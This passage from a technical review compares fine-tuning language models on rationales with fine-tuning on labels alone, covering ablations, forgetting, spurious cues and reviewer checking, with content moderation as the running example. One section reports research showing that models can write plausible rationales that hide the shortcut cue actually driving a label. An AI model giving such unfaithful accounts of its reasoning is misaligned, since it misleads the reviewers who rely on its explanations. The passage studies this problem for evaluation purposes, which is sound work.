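| Without the gradual rise in label weight | 59.51 | 61.27 |

Without scheduled sampling, the triage score is almost the same as with label-only fine-tuning. Taken at face value, this result means that the other parts of the method recover the accuracy lost by using separate prompts, and that scheduled sampling accounts for nearly all the gain over label-only fine-tuning.

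It is puzzling that scheduled sampling would help label accuracy, because the label prompt never contains a rationale. Scheduled sampling can help only by changing the weights that the label and rationale prompts share.

Scheduled sampling may help because the target rationales stay the same when the labels in the prompt change. While the rationale prompt contains the correct label, the model can rely on that label and use the input less. Once some of the labels are wrong, it can write the target rationale reliably only by working out the correct answer from the note, and the label prompt also requires this. If this is the mechanism, scheduled sampling should help most where the model makes many mistakes during training. The ablations fit this loosely, with a gain of 2.6 points on triage, which has 12 classes, and none on BioASQ, which has two. But 82 questions are too few to rule out an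 effect on BioASQ, and the paper has no ablation on PubMedQA.

It is also unclear whether the gaps exceed seed noise, because the paper gives no standard deviations for the ablations. The ablation results appear to be averages over three runs, since one of the BioASQ accuracies, 72.76%, is impossible in a single run of 82 questions but equals 179 correct answers out of 246. If the version without scheduled sampling varied between seeds as much as the label-only model did, its 2.6-point deficit on triage would be 3.7 standard errors and probably a real effect. If it varied as much as the separate-prompt runs, the deficit would be 1.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. The evidence that rationale pretraining (stage 1) improves label accuracy is weaker, since the same two assumptions give 2.4 and 1.1 standard errors.

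### Other differences from the baseline

Reason2Decide scored 5.4 points higher than the separate-prompts method on triage with T5-Base. Removing stage 1 lowered its score by 1.7 points, and removing scheduled sampling lowered it by 2.6. If these effects add up, about one point of the gain comes from something else, possibly the several other differences between the two methods.

One difference is the loss weight. Reason2Decide gives the label a weight of 0.7, which the researchers chose by judgement. For the baseline, they followed the code released with *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, but they don't state the weight they used. A copy of that code's instructions, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, recommends 0.5. In our running example, with each loss averaged over its tokens, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the label's share of the total loss from 25% to 44%. The paper doesn't control for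 this by including a baseline with a weight of 0.7, so it doesn't show how much the difference matters.

The stopping rules also differ. The baselines could stop after five validation checks in a row without improvement. Stage 2 of Reason2Decide applied the same rule only after the scheduled-sampling phase, or after step 6,500 in a 10,000-step run. Macro-F1 on rare classes fluctuates between checks, so a baseline could go five checks without improving by chance and stop before it had finished learning. This might explain some of the very unstable label-only scores. It could also affect the ablation if removing scheduled sampling also removed the delay before early stopping.

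Reason2Decide also trains for longer, because stage 1 is a full training run on the same inputs. Its benefit may come from the rationales or just from the additional passes over the triage notes. Comparing it with a label-only model trained for the same total number of steps would distinguish these explanations. The researchers also tried a few settings for the sampling schedule but don't report doing the same for the baselines.

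The gain over label-only fine-tuning remains, but an engineer who copies only the two stages, without the weight, the schedule and the late stopping, may not get the same result.

### Ending with the answer alone

Reason2Decide keeps the rationale in the loss until the end of training. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) instead removes it partway through, using a method called SFTKey. In stage 1, the model learns to write reasoning followed by an answer, with every token weighted equally. In stage 2, it continues training on the same examples, but only the answer tokens count toward the loss. The model still sees the correct reasoning in its context.

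In our example, stage 2 would reduce the loss for a rationale-first moderation model from 72.4 to 0.4, and the remaining loss would come entirely from the label. This eliminates dilution but not exposure bias, because training still uses only correct rationales.

Across five models and four datasets, SFTKey raised average accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 1.5 to 7.2 points. Much of the gain comes from OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 81.2% on that dataset but changed by less than a point on the other three.

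OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is closer to classification. The table gives accuracy in percent. All versions except ordinary fine-tuning use tags that mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Stage 1 only | Answer tokens only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
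| SmolLM3-3B | 78.8 | 61.8 | 77.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.4 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.8 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 74.4 |

Adding the second stage to the first raised accuracy for two models, by 3.6 and 12.8 points, and lowered it for the other three, by up to 7.8. Adding the tags alone changed accuracy by 17 points for both SmolLM3-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in opposite directions. Because a format change can shift accuracy that much and the runs were not repeated, the effect of the second stage on this dataset is unclear.

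Training on the answer tokens alone, with no first stage, beat the two-stage version for all five models. This fits other evidence that learning to write rationales can lower accuracy. However, the models trained only on answers often stopped using the required format. On OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5-7B never used it, and SmolLM3-3B used it for only 26% of questions.

Unlike in label-only fine-tuning, a model trained on the answer tokens alone still reads the correct reasoning during training. Shi, Kou and colleagues have no label-only baseline, so their results can't show whether SFTKey recovers the accuracy lost by training on rationales. They acknowledge that the second stage lengthens training, and they did not give ordinary fine-tuning the same extra time.

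Ending training on the label would be more promising with label-first output. Because the label would come before the rationale, the last stage would be label-only fine-tuning of a model that had already learned from rationales. The two-stage run by He and colleagues put the label-only stage first and recovered only part of the lost accuracy before reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting between stages

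When a training stage drops an earlier target, the model may forget that target. Suppose the label and the rationale share a single parameter a, with a label loss of (a − 1)² and a rationale loss of (a − 3)². Training on rationales moves a to 3. Training on labels then moves a to 1, where the label loss is 0 but the rationale loss has risen from 0 to 4. A joint last stage that weights the label loss by 0.7 and the rationale loss by 0.3 would settle at a = 1.6, with a label loss of 0.36 and a rationale loss of 1.96.

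In this example, the first stage doesn't affect the final result, because the last stage always ends at the same parameter settings. A real network, however, has many settings that fit the training labels about equally well, and the starting point influences which of them training reaches. An early rationale stage can therefore still improve label accuracy after the targets change.

Reason2Decide avoids most forgetting by keeping rationales in stage 2. With T5-Base on triage, BLEU (word overlap with the reference rationales) was 20.72 after stage 1 alone and 22.74 after both stages. SFTKey drops the reasoning from the loss in stage 2, and one model, SmolLM3-3B, showed signs of forgetting the required format. On OpenR1-Math, the share of its outputs in that format fell from 90% after stage 1 to 65% after stage 2.

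*Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks, strictly one after another. The tasks were to label social-media posts with a mental health problem, one or more emotions, and a positive or negative sentiment. Every target is a label or a list of labels, with no written rationale, so the study is evidence about staging and forgetting but not about how rationales affect accuracy.

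The table gives micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all classes. For the problem and sentiment tasks it equals accuracy.

| Training so far | Problem | Emotion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 29.3 | 56.5 |
| Problem | 73.9 | 46.6 | 86.4 |
| Problem, emotion | 75.5 | 47.0 | 86.4 |
| Problem, emotion, sentiment | 76.2 | 43.9 | 86.4 |
| Emotion | 62.6 | 60.0 | 94.6 |
| Emotion, problem | 68.2 | 59.8 | 93.9 |
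| Emotion, problem, sentiment | 62.6 | 60.5 | 94.6 |

In the emotion-first order, the sentiment stage cut the problem score by 5.6 points, erasing the problem stage's entire gain. In the problem-first order, the sentiment stage cut the emotion score by 3.1 points. Bhat and colleagues conclude that each stage partly overwrites the one before it, and that an engineer's most important task may do best when trained first.

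That advice is based on single runs, and some of the results look odd. Training on emotions added 30.7 points when it came first but only 0.3 when it came second. In the emotion-first order, the problem and sentiment scores were exactly the same at the end as after the first stage. The sentiment scores are also weak evidence, because 94% of the test posts are negative and a model that always answered "negative" would score 93.9. The problem task was trained for up to ten epochs and the others for three, so these runs can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the amount of training.

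They also trained one model to output all three answers at once, and its problem score fell to 19.5, compared with 61.9 for the untrained model. They attribute the drop to interference between the tasks. But this model put nearly every post in one class, and its emotion score of 54.5 was higher than any emotion score from the problem-first order. A failed training run seems at least as likely an explanation as a general weakness of joint training.

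*StartLux-Decision*, by Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), provides stronger evidence of forgetting. They trained models to choose among lettered options, at first on labels alone. For models of up to 9 billion parameters, they used about 2.7 million examples in the first stage and 1.7 million in the next. After both stages, the models had trouble writing rationales. When prompted to reason before answering, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote little or nothing on about 40% of questions, and the 9-billion-parameter model kept writing until it reached the length limit on about 70%. Yoon and colleagues had seen similar damage when they fine-tuned a language model through a classification head.

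Quadrupling the length limit for a model stuck in repetitive loops raised the share of rationales it finished only from 11% to 13%. Reinforcement learning also failed to fix a checkpoint that often wrote empty rationales. After training, the model still skipped the reasoning on about two-thirds of decisions.

The successful approach began with a short supervised stage on 4,000 to 21,000 written rationales per model, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded better probabilities and penalized excessive length. The table gives results on 2,986 held-out questions.

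| Model | Last stage | Accuracy of the direct answer | Accuracy after the rationale | Rationales that finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Supervised rationales | 72.0% | 73.9% | 89.5% |
| 4B | Reinforcement learning | 72.1% | 74.6% | 99.3% |
| 9B | Supervised rationales | 79.4% | 80.0% | 45.9% |
| 9B | Reinforcement learning | 79.4% | 80.3% | 93.9% |
| 27B | Supervised rationales | 77.1% | 78.8% | 97.2% |
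| 27B | Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 79.2% | 97.4% |

At the end of training, writing a rationale first made the same model 0.8 to 2.5 points more accurate than answering directly. Reinforcement learning barely changed the direct answers, so it caused no visible forgetting of the labels.

The supervised rationale stage may have lowered the accuracy of direct answers. The table starts after that stage, so it can't show whether this happened, but a separate benchmark of computational decisions gives reason to suspect it did. The benchmark counts a pair of nearly identical cases as correct only if the model gets both right. With reasoning switched off, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models scored 22.3% and 48.0%, while sister models that never had a rationale stage scored 47.5% and 75.4%.

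The sister models differ in other ways, which may account for some or all of the gap. They process the prompt in both directions, and each is an average of the weights from four training runs. Zhuang and colleagues could test for forgetting by scoring the same model's direct answers just before and after the rationale stage. A platform that adds rationales to a working classifier should run the same check on its labels.

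## What rationales change besides test accuracy

A platform might accept slightly less accurate labels if rationales helped the model handle new kinds of posts or helped reviewers. The usual test set can miss both benefits because its posts come from the same source as the training data and only the labels are scored.

### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Suppose a platform takes its training examples of violating posts from quarrels between users, so nearly all of them tag someone with an @ sign, while its examples of allowed posts rarely do. A model could learn to flag every post that has one. It would do well on test posts gathered the same way and badly on ordinary posts.

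Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, built spurious cues into the training data for four two-class tasks. For each task, they selected 1,000 training examples so that all 500 in one class had a given cue and none of the 500 in the other class did. The cues included long inputs, a first verb in the present tense and a plural first noun.

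They fine-tuned GPT-3, a now long-outdated model with 175 billion parameters, either on labels alone or on human rationales followed by labels. They tested both versions on 500 examples per task in which the cue no longer matched the label. For comparison, they trained both versions on samples with no planted cue. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the cues.

| Task | No cue, label-only | No cue, with rationales | Cue, label-only | Cue, with rationales | Reduction in the accuracy drop |
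|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plausible of two sentences (ComVE) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 1.2 |
| True or false claim (CREAK) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 9.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 15.4 |
| Offensive post (SBIC) | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 6.5 |

The last column overstates the benefit of rationales, because a model that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose. On offensive posts, 4.0 of the 6.5 points come from the lower starting accuracy, and only 2.5 are a real gain over label-only training. On ComVE, the label-only model was still slightly more accurate even with the cue.

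The small differences could also be noise. The largest loss without a cue, 4.0 points, amounts to 20 test examples. Ludan and colleagues report two scores for what appears to be the same label-only condition on e-SNLI, 76.0% in one comparison and 85.8% in another. The gains of 10 and 13 points on CREAK and e-SNLI are more convincing because each is an average over four cues.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the training data is to contain a strong cue. On average, rationales cost GPT-3 1.75 points without a cue and gained it 6.3 points with one. If a share s of datasets contains such a cue, rationales raise expected accuracy when

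6.3s > 1.75(1 − s), so s > 0.22

For the smallest GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on datasets without a strong cue was 13.2 points, and the gain on datasets with one was only 1.8. Rationales would help on average only if more than 88% of datasets contained a strong cue.

Real cues are usually weaker than the planted ones. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue on e-SNLI, rationales helped only when the cue's correlation with the label exceeded about 0.8. If the classes are balanced and half the examples have the cue, a correlation of 0.8 means the cue matches the label 90% of the time.

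When the researchers swapped rationales among training examples with the same label, so that the rationales no longer fit their inputs, the model still kept 2.9 points of a 10.3-point gain. They suggest that even irrelevant rationales distract the model from the cue, but they did not test this. Rationales written by GPT-3 worked nearly as well as human ones, with gains of 8.3 points instead of 10.0 on CREAK and 10.1 instead of 13.1 on e-SNLI.

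### Cues that were already in the data

Rationales had less effect on smaller models facing the spurious cues found in real datasets. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on natural language inference and CommonsenseQA, with the label written before the rationale. They tuned the learning rate separately with and without rationales and used five or ten seeds per comparison, so their study is better controlled than most.

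They identified words associated with a label in the training data, then collected "hard" test examples in which those words are associated with the wrong label. In SNLI, for instance, sentences containing "sleeping" tend to contradict the sentence they are paired with, so an example is hard when the sentence containing "sleeping" follows from the other one.

With little training data, rationales made most of the models more robust on natural language inference. BART-Large, trained on 1,000 examples, gained 2.0 points (standard error 0.9) on hard examples and 1.1 points on the full test set. With more data, rationales tended to make models less robust, except BART-Large. The two T5 models did worse at every training size on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap between the sentences. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed. Within a model family, larger models usually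 gained more or lost less.

Accuracy also depended on what the rationales explained. Rationales for why the correct answer was right raised BART-Large's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2.2 points, although the standard error was 1.3. Rationales for why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and accuracy still fell when they were cut to the same maximum length.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ludan and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, and Ross and colleagues also found gains at that size. In Ludan and colleagues' tests with small BART and T5 models, accuracy did not improve when a cue was present. The studies also differ in output order and cue strength, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters most.

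### Tests on newer models

The most relevant recent test is of moderation under policies the model didn't see in training. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful prompts and responses, either with labels alone or with a rationale before the label. A feature that reliably predicts the label under one policy can be misleading under another. For example, text containing a slur may nearly always be labeled harmful in the training data, but a game's policy may allow slurs.

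The table gives F1 on the harmful class. In the dual-mode version, half of the training examples had rationales, and a marker in the prompt indicated whether the model should write one.

| Training | Output at test time | Usual safety benchmarks | New policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Label | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Rationale-first | Rationale, then label | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Rationale-first, one sentence | Rationale, then label | 0.841 | 0.854 |
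| Dual mode | Label | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual mode | Rationale, then label | 0.846 | 0.868 |

The dual-mode model did equally well on the usual benchmarks with or without a written rationale. Writing one helped on new policies, and longer rationales worked better than single sentences. Most of the gain came from a benchmark whose policies can contradict those in training, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. A gain like this might justify some loss on the usual test set, although here there was no loss.

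The evidence is limited because Sreedhar and colleagues appear to have used only one learning rate, and they averaged results over four sets of outputs from each model rather than over four training runs.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found no such protection from rationales on questions about what characters in a story believe. Its 7-billion-parameter models were trained on stories whose questions a simple rule could often answer. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 94.3% on similar stories but only 35.3% on another dataset. A model fine-tuned only on labels scored 95.8% and 34.2%, and the untrained model scored 43.6% on the second dataset.

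Zhong and colleagues found another simple rule that solves 95% of that dataset, so it is an imperfect test. They also trained on OpenToM, in which they found no shortcut. Reinforcement learning with reasoning reached 89.1% there, compared with 83.1% for label-only fine-tuning and 78.7% for reinforcement learning without reasoning. Rationales may therefore help most when no shortcut works on the training data, which is nearly the opposite of what the GPT-3 experiments suggest.

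A rationale can also introduce a cue of its own. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted cues in the written reasoning, such as whether the final answer fell at an odd or even position in the text. Models trained on this reasoning often kept following the cue after it stopped matching the answer. Similarly, if moderation annotators write longer rationales for violating posts, a model could learn to predict the label from the rationale's length.

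A rationale also may not reveal that a model relied on a cue. The arithmetic experiments in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) suggest that models skip their written steps more when a shortcut is available. Our moderation model could flag a post because of its @ sign and still write that the post threatens someone.

### What label-only training costs

Yoon and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues found that label-only fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write rationales. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TLRD*, using rows of tabular data converted to text. Their tasks included predicting whether a loan applicant would default and sorting dating-profile authors into technical workers, other workers and students. They trained three models with LoRA on labels alone, on free-form rationales followed by labels, and on structured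 rationales followed by labels.

The model that wrote the structured rationales received the correct label, statistics for the whole dataset and similar past cases. It had to discuss the applicant's features, compare them with the statistics and then compare the applicant with the similar cases. The trained model received only the applicant's row, so it had to learn the statistics during training. The table gives F1 on defaults for the loan task and macro-F1 for the job task.

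| Training | Llama 3.1-8B, loans | Qwen3-8B, loans | Gemma 3-12B, loans | Llama 3.1-8B, jobs | Qwen3-8B, jobs | Gemma 3-12B, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.5 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 46.0 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Label-only | 28.3 | 19.0 | 28.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 58.7 |
| Free-form rationales | 19.9 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 46.8 | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| Structured rationales | 25.1 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 54.2 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

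Free-form rationales beat label-only fine-tuning in one of the six comparisons, and structured rationales beat it in three. Two of those three wins were with Qwen, whose label-only version scored lower on both tasks than Qwen without fine-tuning and had evidently trained badly. Liang and colleagues did not search systematically for good training settings.

When asked for a rationale, the label-only models often produced malformed text or just another label. Gemma's score on the job task also fell from 58.7 to 49.0, below its score before fine-tuning. In one case, it classified a worker as a student because the profile mentioned a master's program.

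For a platform that needs one model to write both the label and the rationale, 49.0 is therefore a fairer baseline than 58.7. Gemma trained with structured rationales scored 2.6 points lower than the label-only model, but 7.1 points higher than that model did when asked to explain its labels. A platform could also keep the label-only model and train a separate one to write rationales, though the rationales might not support the labels.

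Label-only training may also make a model worse at identifying what drove its prediction. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked models to name the input word that mattered most to a label, blank out that word, or edit the text to change the label. They counted an answer as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's prediction.

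The share of faithful answers fell in 12 of 18 comparisons after training on labels. On news topics, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's score for naming a word that affected its prediction fell from 0.25 to 0.13. Training on answers built from words that had measurably affected the model's predictions raised the share in 15 of 18 comparisons, without significantly changing classification performance. These answers are single words or small edits, so they are only indirect evidence about free-text rationales, but they suggest that a model can learn to justify its labels more faithfully with little loss of accuracy.

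### Better answers with worse reasoning

A model can also become more accurate while its rationales get worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on step-by-step rationales from a much larger model for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then split the rationales into steps and had another language model check each one for factual errors. They gave this judge the question, the correct answer and a single step, and told it to ignore tone and fluency.

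| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, single most likely output | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Steps with an error, according to the judge | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| The same, on questions both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Steps with an error, first clinical expert | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Steps with an error, second clinical expert | 23.7% | 36.6% |

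The two experts reviewed 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. Both found lower error rates than the judge did, but both also found that the rate rose by about 13 percentage points after training. In one example, both versions of the model chose the correct answer, but the trained version confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

The answers could improve without better reasoning because the untrained model often already ranked the correct option second. It did so on 123 of the 159 questions that the majority vote got right only after training, and a small shift in probability was enough to change the answer. Writing a sound rationale is harder because the model must get many separate medical facts right, and the final answer can be correct even when some of them are wrong.

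Some of the damage came from rationales that the larger model wrote after seeing the answer. These made up only 4.3% of the training set, but with them removed, errors on a sample of 500 questions rose by 11.8 points instead of 16.0. This is another reason to be cautious about showing the correct label to a rationale writer.

Errors increased less in larger Qwen3 models. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy, improved in both its answers and its reasoning. Errors did not increase on a set of school science questions with short rationales closely tied to the answer. A one-sentence moderation rationale may be more like those short rationales than like the rationale for a diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues also had no label-only version, so they can't show whether the rationales made answers more accurate than labels alone would have.

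### Using a rationale to check a label

A reviewer who relies on rationales can accept a wrong label because its rationale looks sound, or reject a correct one because its rationale contains an error.

A rationale can cite correct numbers and support its label even when the label is wrong. In checks of Liang and colleagues' structured rationales on four classification tasks, only 15 of about 69,000 cited numbers were wrong. Another language model, given each rationale without its conclusion, inferred the same label as the classifier in 97% to 100% of cases. Yet Gemma's F1 on loan defaults was only 25.7, while a model that predicted default for every applicant would score about 15.

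Five raters with backgrounds in computer science, not lending, gave the loan rationales an average of 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in making decisions. They scored how useful the rationales seemed, not whether the rationales helped anyone catch wrong labels.

Errors like those in the medical study cause the opposite problem. Suppose our moderation model labels 900 of 1,000 posts correctly, and a reviewer reopens every post whose rationale contains a factual error. If 60% of the rationales for wrong labels and 20% of those for correct labels contain an error, the reviewer reopens 60 posts with wrong labels and 180 with correct ones. If training raises the 20% to 40%, the reviewer reopens 360 posts with correct labels. The share of reopened posts with a wrong label then falls from 25% to 14%, although the model's labels are as accurate as before. Either way, the reviewer misses 40 wrong labels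 because their rationales contain no error.

Cautious wording and the label's probability are both poor substitutes for checking the facts. Within each medical rationale, steps with words of doubt were more likely to be wrong, but the model used such words about as often after training as before, even though it made far more errors. *Reasoning's Razor* found that models that write a rationale first often give a wrong label a probability near 1.

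It is safer for reviewers to treat the rationale as a list of claims to check against the post and its context. If the rationale for our post is that the writer urges a group to bring weapons, a reviewer can check whether the account belongs to a baseball club. If a model with rationales is three percentage points less accurate, it mislabels 30 more posts per 1,000. Its rationales make up for that only if they help reviewers correct at least 30 more labels than they would without them, after subtracting any correct labels the rationales lead them to overturn. A platform can measure this by giving one group of reviewers labels with rationales and another group labels from a label-only model, then comparing their final decisions.
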